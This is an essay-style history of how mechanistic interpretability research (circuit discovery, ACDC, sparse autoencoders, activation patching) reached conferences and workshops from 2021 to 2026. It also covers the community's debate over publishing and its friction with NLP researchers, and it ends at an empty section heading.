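*Interpretability in the Wild* was the only one of the three ICLR 2023 papers with a known workshop presentation. Wang and colleagues showed it at the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS, which met online on 9 December 2022. Jacob Steinhardt, whom NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* lists as an organiser, co-authored both this paper and the grokking paper. The abstracts for the workshop and on ICLR's page give 28 heads instead of 26, most likely because both pages kept an early abstract while the authors went on refining the circuit.

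The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because success is easy to score, the prompts can be varied in a controlled way, and the results can be compared with the known circuit. GPT-2 small got 79.7% of the paper's prompts right.

### Finding circuits automatically

Wang and his colleagues had found their circuit largely by hand. Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated one step of this work in "Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability". Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph of connected components. Starting at the output, it replaces the value passed along each connection with the value from a different prompt. If the model's answer barely changes, it deletes the connection, and the connections that remain are the proposed circuit. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a year so that it is later than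 one in the prompt, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. NeurIPS accepted the paper as a spotlight in 2023.

Syed and colleagues' attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all these replacements at once, was a direct response to the amount of computation ACDC needs. Callum McDougall and colleagues had a narrower aim in their paper on copy suppression, which was to explain everything that a single attention head in GPT-2 small does. If earlier layers are about to predict a word that has already occurred in the text, this head lowers that word's probability. In "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely. They estimated that this behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. They also explained why a few heads in the indirect object circuit had seemed to work against the correct answer.

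NeurIPS lists both teams on the programme for ATTRIB in December 2023. Neither paper reached a main track, and both appeared in the BlackboxNLP proceedings in November 2024, about a year after the preprints. Saphra and Wiegreffe observed in 2024 that mechanistic researchers had started to engage with general machine learning conferences but not with specialised NLP venues. They mention that the ACL's old preprint rules had put people off, and that the ACL had since relaxed them. The new rules may have made an NLP venue easier to choose, though neither team is known to have given this as its reason.

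### Sparse autoencoders, from forum post to ICLR

The sparse autoencoder paper took the most steps to reach a main conference track, appearing first on a forum, then on arXiv, then at a workshop. It started from the problem of recovering features that overlap because of superposition.

#### The forum report

On 13 December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture posted *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They said the results were preliminary and incomplete, and that they were sharing them early so others could work on the problem in parallel.

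Their main experiment used artificial data. They made up a set of feature directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and generated fake "activations" by adding together a few features at a time. To make the data more realistic, they let some features occur more often than others and made some tend to occur together. They then trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the data, with a penalty for using many features at once, and checked whether it had found the original directions. For each true feature $g$ in the set $G$, they took the most similar learned feature $f$ in the set $F$, and averaged the similarities:

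$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{f \in F} \cos(f, g)$$

A score of 1 means that the autoencoder recovered every feature. Scores came close to 1 as long as the penalty was neither too strong nor too weak, and the acceptable range covered almost a factor of ten. The autoencoder could also have up to about eight times as many features as the data without losing much accuracy. The result surprised the team, because an autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding the features that generated it.

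The true features of a real language model are unknown, so the researchers proposed three indirect signs of success. One was that autoencoders of different sizes should learn similar features. When they tried these on a small six-layer language model, the results differed so much from those on the toy data that they could not say whether the method had worked.

#### Replications and the arXiv paper

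The posts listed on LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* page show what happened over the next nine months:

| Date | Post |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2022 | The interim report |
| 30 April 2023 | A short update from the original project |
| 2 June 2023 | A replication of the toy experiments |
| 16 June 2023 | A replication on small transformers |
| 5 July 2023 | Logan Riggs tentatively reports over 600 understandable features in a small model |
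| 17 July 2023 | Hoagy Cunningham reports that the method beats alternatives on an automated test |
| 21 September 2023 | The announcement of the full paper |
| 5 October 2023 | Anthropic's Towards Monosemanticity |

The original code was proprietary, so the people who replicated the toy experiments wrote and published their own. Riggs and Cunningham then became co-authors of the full paper with Sharkey, from the original team.

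Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to two real language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Given an activation $x$, their autoencoder computes feature strengths $c$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

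The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\alpha$ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

They scored the features with a method from OpenAI. A language model reads texts on which a feature is active, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. By this measure, the learned features in the early layers were much easier to interpret than neurons or the output of standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. Individual scores varied widely. Among the first five features in one layer, one for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, while one that the language model described as "actions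 performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means the predictions were negatively correlated with the feature's activity.

Their other main test used the indirect object task. They changed a name in the prompt and measured how many features they had to replace to make the model answer as if it had read the changed prompt. They needed fewer features than with principal component analysis, a standard way to break data into components. They used Conmy's ACDC algorithm to choose which features to replace first. The paper therefore relied on two others in the table, both less than a year old.

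#### Criticism and acceptance

The announcement drew criticism on LessWrong. One commenter noted that the paper had no related work section, that most citations in its introduction were to other safety teams, and that there was a lot of similar academic research, of which he listed several examples. One author replied that he had searched mainly for work on sparse coding, admitted that the list exposed a gap in his knowledge, and promised to add more background. Conference reviewers often make the same objection about missing related work.

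Cunningham and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at ATTRIB in December 2023. It was also a poster at ICLR in Vienna in May 2024, seventeen months after the interim forum report and eight months after the preprint. The ICLR proceedings list the authors in a different order, so the paper is cited there as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). Anthropic's researchers, who had worked on the same idea independently, published once, on their own site, in October 2023. They credited both the interim report and Cunningham's paper.

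Peer review did not settle how useful sparse autoencoders are. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that standard quality scores are broadly similar for trained transformers and for ones with random weights. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the features reflect what a model has learned. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving the method lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks. Sam Marks disputed part of the team's reasoning, arguing that even a perfect list of a model's features might not produce better probes, so poor results with probes don't show that the list is wrong.

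### How open were the main tracks?

The main tracks were open to at least some of this work throughout the period. NeurIPS accepted the causal abstraction paper in 2021, before Anthropic had published anything on transformer circuits. Acceptance did not require a university post, since Nanda had started the grokking project independently and Wang was an undergraduate. But their co-authors included Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who knew how to write for reviewers, and an outsider without a co-author like him might have fared worse.

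Workshops made little difference to acceptance. Only two of the seven main-track papers are known to have been at one, and both were due at ICLR in late September, more than two months before the workshop. Their authors used the workshop to show a finished paper to more people. Only the copy suppression and attribution patching papers went from a NeurIPS workshop to a later peer-reviewed venue, which was another workshop.

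The twelve papers don't show how often reviewers rejected mechanistic work. They also come from a small circle of researchers, since Nanda or Conmy co-wrote seven of them. ICLR is the best place to look for rejected papers because it keeps them public. The acceptance rate for its 2021–2023 submissions that mention circuits or mechanistic interpretability could be compared with the overall rate, which was about 32% in 2023.

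A more practical difference between the routes is who could object to a paper, and where. NeurIPS and ICLR publish the reviews of accepted papers, so readers can check what three or four independent reviewers thought of the grokking paper before it was published. The nearest equivalent for the superposition paper is the comments that Anthropic invited. *EIS XIII* (2024), a critical post about Anthropic's later work on sparse autoencoders, complains of oversold claims and missing references to earlier research on misleading interpretations, and adds that peer review normally mitigates such problems. The complaint is reasonable, although the LessWrong commenter who found a similar gap in Cunningham's paper was not a reviewer.

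## Why did a dedicated workshop form only in 2024?

The first mechanistic interpretability workshop at one of the three big conferences took place at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024. Any explanation of why nobody held one earlier is an inference, because none of the organisers seems to have given a reason and no rejected proposal from 2021 to 2023 has surfaced. This doesn't show that nobody proposed one, since the conferences publish only the proposals they accept. In 2022 and 2023, the NeurIPS chairs sent each team of applicants a short summary instead of their full reviews, according to Sedghi and colleagues and Lin and colleagues.

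A dedicated workshop formed only in 2024 most likely because, until about 2023, too few people worked on circuits, and too few of those had the academic connections to put together a convincing proposal. Competition for slots, the availability of other outlets and reluctance to publish probably mattered less.

### Competition for slots

In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2022*, Sedghi, Lin and colleagues (2022) asked reviewers to consider how important and topical a workshop's problem was, how good its invited speakers were, how much time it left for discussion, and how diverse and experienced its organisers were. They also wanted to know how the workshop differed from the hundreds NeurIPS had already hosted, which anyone proposing a workshop on circuits could easily have explained.

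The table shows how many workshop proposals the conferences accepted in years with published totals. The last column counts accepted workshops whose titles are mainly about interpretability or explanation.

| Conference | Proposals | Accepted | Rate | Dedicated workshops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 131 | 60 | 46% | 1 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 106 | 63 | 59% | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 167 | 58 | 35% | 1 |
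| NeurIPS 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27% | 1 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22% | 3 |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% | 1 |

Competition for slots does not seem to explain why dedicated interpretability workshops were missing. The one year without any, 2022, was the year when NeurIPS accepted the largest share of workshop proposals. In 2024, NeurIPS had almost twice as many proposals and fewer places, but still accepted "Interpretable AI: Past, Present and Future" (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*). For December 2026, it accepted three dedicated workshops from 454 valid proposals (NeurIPS, 2026).

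ICML was even more selective in 2026, and its programme included the mechanistic interpretability workshop. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) explain how they chose 44 workshops from 247 proposals, up from about 150 the year before. As the only two judges, they first dropped every proposal with a shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers or an unclear division of work among the organisers. That left about 70, all of which they thought would have made great workshops. They then compared proposals on similar topics and made the final cuts partly on personal taste. At least 60 of the 247 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, so a team with a less fashionable topic may have faced fewer direct rivals.

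Acceptance rates also depend on how much space the venue has. *Workshops at ICLR 2025*, by Sui, Alquier and colleagues, reports that ICLR accepted 20 of 103 workshop proposals in 2024 and 40 of 122 in 2025, when the organisers doubled capacity by spreading workshops over two days. In 2026 it accepted 40 of 135, as many as the rooms in Rio de Janeiro allowed (ICLR, 2026). A low rate can therefore reflect limited space as well as a large number of applicants.

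The comparison over time has a weakness. The interpretability proposals that succeeded in 2024 and 2026 may have been much stronger than anything a team could have written in 2022, so their success does not show that an earlier one would have been accepted. Bad luck is also possible. If one team had applied to NeurIPS in all three years with average chances, the probability of three rejections would have been

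$$(1 - 0.46)(1 - 0.59)(1 - 0.35) \approx 0.14$$

or about one in seven. In 2021 and 2023, a proposal on circuits might also have lost to the XAI workshops that NeurIPS did accept, if the chairs thought the subjects too similar. There was no such rival on the 2022 list. Slots may explain why a particular team failed in a particular year, but they are a poor explanation for three years without a workshop.

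### The size of the field

A workshop needs an audience and reviewers. In its call for proposals, NeurIPS (2022) asked for topics relevant to an appreciable fraction of its community and programmes that would attract a medium-sized audience. Its limits on reviewers' workload also meant that a workshop needed at least as many reviewers as submissions. If 40 people had submitted papers on circuits in 2022, the organisers would have needed about 40 other people who could judge them, or would have had to ask the submitters to review each other's work.

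Other rules would have been awkward for a field concentrated in a few organisations. Organisers could not give talks at their own workshop and were supposed to stay out of decisions on papers from their own organisation. In mid-2022 many of the best-known circuits researchers worked at Anthropic, and a team made up of Anthropic employees would have needed outsiders to judge their colleagues' papers. The chairs had also criticised teams whose members had all recently graduated from the same institution.

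It is hard to say how many circuits researchers there were. Nanda called the field small but fast-growing in his contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's forum post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). A reader who replied thought very few people worked on interpretability compared with those making AI more powerful, but neither the reader nor Nanda gave a number.

The website of the 2024 ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop introduced the field with fourteen works, starting with the Circuits thread. Only four of them had appeared by 6 June 2022, the deadline for that year's NeurIPS workshop proposals, and eight are dated 2023 or 2024. The list exaggerates the field's growth, because people who write calls for papers tend to cite recent work. Still, a team applying in 2022 would have had a handful of papers to support its proposal, some of them published only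 on Anthropic's website.

By July 2024 there were enough papers for a dedicated workshop. The Vienna workshop accepted 93, more than twice as many as ICML's XAI workshop in 2021. It took submissions for only 17 days, so most authors must have started their work before submissions opened.

The small size of the field is a good explanation for the lack of a dedicated workshop in 2021 and 2022, but a weaker one for 2023. The mechanistic papers at ATTRIB and BlackboxNLP in December 2023 would together have made a programme about the size of the 2021 NeurIPS workshop on explanations for debugging, and researchers had already met for two days at MIT in May 2023.

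### Other places to publish

Circuits researchers may have felt little need for a dedicated workshop, because they already had the forums and, from 2022, could submit mechanistic papers to workshops on safety and attribution. Distill's editors argued for informal comments over journal reviews, and their argument applies to workshops too.

But these outlets were all still available in 2024, so they can't fully explain why a workshop formed then. The organisers in Vienna also thought the existing arrangement had a drawback. They wrote that much of the work took place in "relatively disparate circles", with separate threads in industry and academia that used slightly different notation and terminology. They wanted to bring the two together, which the forums had not done. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that many researchers who analysed language models at NLP conferences did not know that a community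 was growing on the forums.

By 2024 the subject had also become popular with students, who needed papers that a university would recognise. Hobbhahn and Chan noted that blog posts, however good, usually didn't count as research in traditional academia. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, as saying that researchers who had not yet started a PhD were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. They also mention that charities connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, had given millions in grants for this research. As more students and academics joined, a recognised meeting at a major conference became more useful to the field.

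### Reluctance to publish

Some researchers thought that publishing mechanistic work could do harm, because someone who understands a network better may also be able to build a more powerful one. They used the term "capabilities" for what AI systems can do, as opposed to how safely they do it. H3, a new language model design, was one reason for the debate in 2023. People in AI safety feared that interpretability research had made this advance possible.

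#### The case for publishing and the worry

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two alignment researchers, began their post with the benefits of publishing. Alignment is probably hard and will need many people building on each other's results, and newcomers can't read documents that circulate in private. Publishing also gets researchers noticed and gives the field legitimacy. Researchers who expect readers to check their work tend to explain it better and make sure the findings are robust. Hobbhahn and Chan thought mechanistic work especially suited academic venues because it was less speculative than other safety research and overlapped with established fields.

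Against this, they described three ways in which the research might speed up capabilities:

- An attempt to make a network more interpretable might also make it more capable. They knew of no case in which this had happened.
- Other researchers might use a finding as the starting point for a more powerful model. The authors of two recent papers on capabilities had confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads was a core motivation.
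- Interpretability tools might let developers find problems and test changes faster.

They thought the effect so far had been small but worried it would grow, because they expected a method's value for capabilities to be roughly proportional to its value for alignment. If this is right, past papers did little harm only because the methods did not yet work well, and a breakthrough would bring both the largest benefit and the largest risk. It also could not be taken back once it was online.

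Hobbhahn and Chan ranked the options for sharing research by effort and audience size, from private documents shared with trusted colleagues, to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, then arXiv, then a conference. Each step reached more people, but a smaller proportion of them cared about alignment. They recommended deciding case by case, first showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a small, trusted group and publishing low-risk work widely. They considered a paper describing one more circuit to be very low risk.

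#### What other researchers thought

They asked other people for opinions and published five. Nanda opposed secrecy. He cared more about which research people chose to do than about whether they published it, since he thought work that would cause harm if published was mostly not worth doing. He wanted a large field that included academics, even if some of them would be excited about capabilities. A contributor who gave only the name Richard also wanted to publish almost everything, and thought the alignment community had far bigger things to worry about.

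Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, doubted that mechanistic work was a special case. Most methods that made models more interpretable had also made them perform worse, so he thought such methods were especially worth publishing. Like Nanda, he questioned whether people should do research that was too risky to publish.

The other two were more cautious. A contributor named Lucius argued that the field had caused no harm because it had "barely figured out the first thing" about the inside of neural networks. He thought real alignment would require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand, and that people with this knowledge could also build much more capable systems. He wanted researchers to develop norms of secrecy, and possibly confidentiality agreements, before they needed them. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, would have preferred a large interpretability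 community that shared its findings only internally and promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

In the replies to Hobbhahn and Chan, one reader argued that publication would help interpretability far more than capabilities, because interpretability had so few researchers and capabilities so many. Another answered that the two fields were a single "tech tree", and that nobody could tell in advance which insights would help only alignment. James Payor thought that researchers overestimated the benefits of publishing, and suggested invitation-only workshops as a way to get more people involved.

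An academic at the University of Melbourne had the opposite impression, that interpretability researchers published too little at conferences and perhaps too much on blogs. He wanted the field to recruit university researchers aggressively. His colleagues were going to publish something anyway, he argued, and it would be better if they published on interpretability than on capabilities. He acknowledged that recruiting them would weaken the influence of LessWrong's norms, including those on publishing.

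#### How much difference it made

The five opinions show that caution was a serious position among researchers close to the field in 2023, but not the only one. They are not a representative sample, since Hobbhahn and Chan chose whom to ask.

Even the cautious position does not explain the missing workshop very well. Hobbhahn and Chan's recommendation would have allowed most circuits papers to be published, because few of them contained the fundamental insights that worried people. Anyone who wanted secrecy would also have avoided the forums, which were public. Someone who posted a result on the Alignment Forum but didn't submit it to a conference had more likely decided that submitting was too much work.

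Reluctance may have influenced the form of some meetings. If the 2023 conference at MIT was invite-only, it was the kind of event Payor had in mind. But a small conference can be invite-only for many ordinary reasons, and the organisers are not known to have been concerned about capabilities.

### Academic standing and habits

Many mechanistic interpretability researchers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that these researchers brought a separate culture, shaped by concern about existential risk, and were often unfamiliar with earlier work on language models. Some of them got papers into NeurIPS and ICLR, but proposing a workshop was harder because it required contacts among potential speakers, a list of reviewers and some experience of running events.

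Academics also had doubts about the field. In reply to Hobbhahn and Chan, one reader reported that many of the more experienced academics they had met thought its aims were too ambitious, which might put them off working on it. Conference reviewers and workshop chairs come from the same group. The reader expected more published results to change the academics' minds.

Some of the separation was by choice. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that BlackboxNLP and the ACL conferences struggled to attract mechanistic researchers, who preferred machine learning venues and new workshops. In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, one of BlackboxNLP's founders, publicly invited them to submit, reminding them that it had been the largest workshop in NLP for several years and that all the main NLP conferences had an interpretability track. That December, BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability, where Nanda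 acknowledged that his community had not engaged much with the specialised NLP venues.

The ACL's old preprint rules barred authors from posting a paper under their own names from a month before the submission deadline until the decision, a long wait for people used to sharing results immediately. The ACL dropped this restriction in early 2024. The rules can help explain why circuits researchers avoided the NLP conferences, but they did not apply to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. If anything, they gave the community another reason to start a workshop at one of those.

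The researchers' earlier lack of standing explains the timing better. By the time the Vienna team applied, some of its members had papers in the main tracks, which workshop chairs would recognise. Researchers at NLP conferences had also begun to call their own work "mechanistic interpretability", so more people might organise, review for or attend a workshop of that name.

### The first workshop as a test

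The workshop in Vienna had seven organisers:

| Organiser | Position in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Fazl Barez | Research fellow, University of Oxford |
| Mor Geva | Assistant professor, Tel Aviv University, and visiting researcher, Google Research |
| Lawrence Chan | Doctoral student, UC Berkeley |
| Atticus Geiger | Pr(Ai)²R Group |
| Kayo Yin | Doctoral student, UC Berkeley |
| Neel Nanda | Research engineer, Google DeepMind |
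| Max Tegmark | Professor, MIT |

A team like this would have been hard to assemble in 2021. Nanda and Chan were known on the alignment forums and had published the grokking paper at ICLR in 2023. Geiger and Geva came from research on language models, and Geiger was the first author of the causal abstraction paper at NeurIPS in 2021. Two of the seven members were professors. The members came from six institutions, so they could divide the reviewing so that no one judged papers from their own institution.

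The makeup of the organizing team also suggests that worries about publishing had limited influence by then. Chan, who had co-written the post that recommended caution, was now inviting strangers to present their findings at a large machine learning conference. The call for papers had no special rule for results that might advance capabilities. This was consistent with Chan's earlier position, since he and Hobbhahn had always thought that most work of this kind was safe to publish.

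Nanda called the workshop a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy in academia, meaning that the legitimacy came first. This is the closest any organiser seems to have come to explaining the timing. The order of events supports his explanation, since main-track papers appeared from 2021 to 2023, before the 2024 workshop. A new field usually moves from informal meetings to the main conference. Nanda had an interest in presenting the field as established, but he was also admitting that recognition had taken a while.

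#### What the organisers wanted

Authors could submit papers of four or eight pages, including work under review elsewhere. To favour new work, the organisers refused anything that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. Reviewing was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. On a forum, readers could see who had written a post, and a well-known name probably helped it get attention. A newcomer therefore had a better chance of a neutral reading at the workshop.

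The organisers of the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop also invited contributions that conferences often undervalue, including negative results, software, tutorials and clear explanations of difficult ideas. They acknowledged the criticism that researchers relied on cherry-picked toy tasks, and asked for cases in which mechanistic methods beat simpler ones in a "fair fight". They also wanted to know which explanations in earlier papers might be illusions.

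Judging by their titles, three of the five prize-winning papers dealt with these problems by examining the field's own methods. One tested claims about circuits statistically, another discussed how counterfactual experiments can mislead researchers, and the third measured progress in dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, using models that play board games. Saphra was on the panel with Geiger, Arthur Conmy and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research group that releases open language models. Olah gave the last talk by video link.

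The field's size and standing could explain why the workshop formed in 2024. There were enough papers, the team combined academic and industry experience, and the programme included people from both communities. But the field grew and gained respect over the same period, so we can't tell which mattered more. We also can't tell whether a proposal a year earlier would have succeeded.

### The workshops after 2024

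The workshop did not become annual right away. In 2024, NeurIPS accepted no workshop with "mechanistic interpretability" in its title, although it accepted Interpretable AI and a second ATTRIB workshop. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite another series that started outside the big conferences in 2024, the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshops, with Tegmark and David Bau among the organisers.

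The second mechanistic interpretability workshop took place at NeurIPS in December 2025, seventeen months after the first, and was one of 63 workshops there that year (NeurIPS, 2025). More than 600 people attended, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the abstract for the third workshop. That number may be too high, since it comes from organisers making the case for another workshop. Even if it is, the audience was much larger than the medium-sized one NeurIPS asked workshops to aim for in 2022.

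The third workshop was at ICML in Seoul in July 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed it around a debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. Roughly, ambitious researchers want to reverse engineer networks as completely as possible, while pragmatic ones judge interpretability by whether it helps with a task, such as catching a model's bad behaviour. In 2024 the organisers had listed usefulness as one of many open questions, but by 2026 it was the main subject of debate.

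The submission rules had also changed. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's newsletter *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), the organisers welcomed papers that ICML had already accepted for its main conference, which the 2024 organisers would have turned away. These authors didn't need a workshop to get their papers published, so in 2026 the workshop was partly a place for them to meet others working on the same subject.

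In December 2026, NeurIPS will have no workshop with "mechanistic" in its title, but interpretability will have a larger place on the programme than in any year from 2021 to 2023. "Interpretability as a Science", on rigorous foundations for understanding language models, will meet in Sydney, as will a workshop on explainable AI in scientific research and the third ATTRIB workshop. "Interpretability for Discovery", on finding new knowledge inside AI models, will meet in Atlanta the same weekend.

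## What did the lack of a shared venue cost, and what did it allow?

The main drawback was that two groups of researchers studied language models without reading much of each other's work. The newer group sometimes repeated older results or credited a method to the wrong paper. But circuits researchers could publish quickly, at any length and without an academic post. A workshop would probably have reduced the drawbacks a little. It would have kept most of the benefits, because researchers can post a result online and also present it at a workshop.

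### Two communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe blame the split between circuits and NLP researchers on a historical accident. Circuits researchers moved from computer vision, where their aims were new, to language models, where NLP researchers who met at the ACL conferences had been publishing similar analyses since 2016. Many of the newcomers took up the subject because they believed that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding the models better would reduce it.

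The NLP and mechanistic communities differed more in their members than in their methods. NLP researchers had already debated questions that circuits researchers would take up later, such as whether a neuron that correlates with a concept has any role in processing it. NLP researchers drew more on linguistics and on automata theory, the study of what simple abstract machines can compute, while the mechanistic community cared more about circuits and about how abilities develop during training.

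Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, relied on the field's culture and "research taste" to separate it from other interpretability research, as Saphra and Wiegreffe point out. They count four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use by 2024:

- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network
- any research on a network's internals
- anything that members of the mechanistic community produce
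- any interpretability research, especially on language models

The label had started to spread to other research communities before the first workshop of that name. In July 2023, Wiegreffe (2023) used it in an ACL workshop talk, *Two Views of LM Interpretability*, for one of two ways of studying a language model. The other was to prompt the model and question it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe are on the NLP side by their own test, which sorts researchers by background and contacts. They published their history at BlackboxNLP, and Yonatan Belinkov, one of the critics they quote, co-edited the proceedings. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the critics are largely right that mechanistic researchers reinvent existing methods, but they also credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular, and they want the two sides to connect. They are wary of the truce that seems to have followed. Many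 NLP researchers now call their own work mechanistic, partly because mechanistic work attracts students and grants. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the shared label hides a division that still causes duplicated research, though they don't estimate how much.

### Activation patching

Activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value on another prompt, is the clearest case of misplaced credit. Nanda's guide credited it to the 2022 paper on factual editing, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020.

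In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed mediation analysis from statistics, where researchers use it to separate the routes by which a cause has its effect. For example, a drug might act directly on an illness but also cause a headache that leads patients to take aspirin, which has effects of its own. Vig and colleagues treated a neuron or an attention head like the aspirin, as an intermediate step between cause and effect. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she", which came to about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13.1.

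To find out how much of this change passed through one component $z$, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave $z$ the value it would have had for "man". If $y$ is the ratio, the indirect effect of $z$ is

$$\text{IE}(z) = \frac{y_{z \leftarrow z_{\text{man}}}(\text{nurse})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1$$

This is activation patching under another name. They found that a small part of the network accounted for much of the gender bias, and that larger models were more biased.

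The other 2020 paper, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, was the forerunner of the causal abstraction work. In it, Geiger, Richardson and Potts studied how BERT handles the word "not". "Dance" implies "move", but negation reverses the implication, so "not move" implies "not dance". After standard training, BERT was right on 94.4% of their test pairs without a negation and only 2.2% of those with one. Further training raised its accuracy on the negated pairs to 90.0%. They then intervened on BERT's internal states, and on large subsets of the examples its behaviour matched a simple algorithm that works out the relation between two words and reverses it if "not" is present. They cited Vig and colleagues.

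So the basic operation was old by 2022. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and his colleagues changed the procedure by restoring states in a damaged prompt, and they measured the effect of each state $h$ as

$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,h \leftarrow h_{\text{clean}}}[o] - P_{*}[o]$$

Here $P_*[o]$ is the probability of the right answer $o$ after the noise is added. Across 1,000 facts in a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Identifying this location was new, and so was using it to edit the fact.

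They acknowledged the work of Vig and colleagues by citing it in the description of their method, and Belinkov co-wrote both papers. The error appeared later, in a popular guide.

A workshop probably wouldn't have prevented it. Vig and colleagues had presented a shorter version of their paper in the main track of NeurIPS 2020, a conference that circuits researchers followed, so those researchers had access to the work. They learned the technique from the paper they happened to read, and conferences don't review glossaries. A workshop could have helped only indirectly, if somebody like Belinkov had met Nanda there before Nanda wrote his glossary.

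### Sparse coding

Sparse autoencoders have a similar history. Saphra and Wiegreffe list work on sparse representations in NLP going back to 2018, including SPINE, by Anant Subramanian and colleagues, and Word2Sense (2019). SPINE started from existing word vectors, which represent each word with hundreds of numbers that mean little individually. Its autoencoder converted each vector into a longer one with few active entries, and people found the new entries easier to interpret.

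Much of the method therefore existed five years before the work on language models' activations: an autoencoder with more dimensions than the original, training that favoured few active dimensions, and a test of whether the results meant anything to people. Activations were a new object of study because a word vector of this kind is the same wherever the word appears, while a language model produces new activations for every token in its context, as steps in its computation. Cunningham and colleagues could therefore swap features during a task and see the answer change. The theory of superposition, which researchers could test in toy models, also gave them a reason to expect hidden features.

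NLP researchers disagreed about what was new. Shauli Ravfogel complained in 2023 about a post whose claims, apart from "the autoencoder bit", he had mostly seen published before. He suspected that many of the findings didn't need the autoencoder. He treated the method as new, but Saphra and Wiegreffe placed it in an older line of work too.

A pseudonymous social media user also complained in 2023 that Anthropic should ground its research in existing topics such as compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from a few measurements. Elhage and colleagues had discussed compressed sensing in their superposition paper, so the complaint could at most be that they hadn't taken it far enough.

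Repeating a known mistake is more serious than missing a citation. At the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman published one of the papers that taught NLP researchers to compare probes on trained networks with probes on random ones. The same problem later arose with sparse autoencoders on random transformers. A reviewer who remembered the probing debates would probably have asked for this comparison early on, and a shared workshop would likely have had such a reviewer.

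### The complaints of 2023

The argument became public in 2023, after mechanistic papers had begun to appear at academic conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected posts by NLP researchers:

| Researcher | Target | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Yonatan Belinkov | A paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling language models through their representations | Important work, but it did not engage with about five years of research |
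| Shauli Ravfogel | A post that used an autoencoder | It ignored much previous work, which was "not atypical" |
| Yoav Artzi | A claimed ability of language models | A 2014 paper had a similar example, though newer models probably did it much better |
| Michael Saxon | A large group of people studying language models | They did not engage meaningfully with the ACL literature |
| Jacob Andreas | No one by name | It was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again" |

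The complaints vary in strength. Artzi's is mild, and Belinkov opened his with praise. Saxon also blamed NLP's own institutions, because the ACL's preprint rules put early-career researchers at a disadvantage and drove them elsewhere. The sample is small, and the people who chose it sympathise with the complaints. Not all of the complaints are about circuits research, since Zou and his colleagues studied representations as a whole and did not trace circuits.

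*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, records that mechanistic researchers defended their work by arguing that detailed explanations of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave. This is a fair defence of the work on induction heads. NLP researchers had described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour, but Olsson and colleagues explained how pairs of heads work together, and Saphra and Wiegreffe say the discovery excited the NLP community. The defence is weak for work that only trains a probe, because probing was a standard NLP technique.

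### The panel at BlackboxNLP

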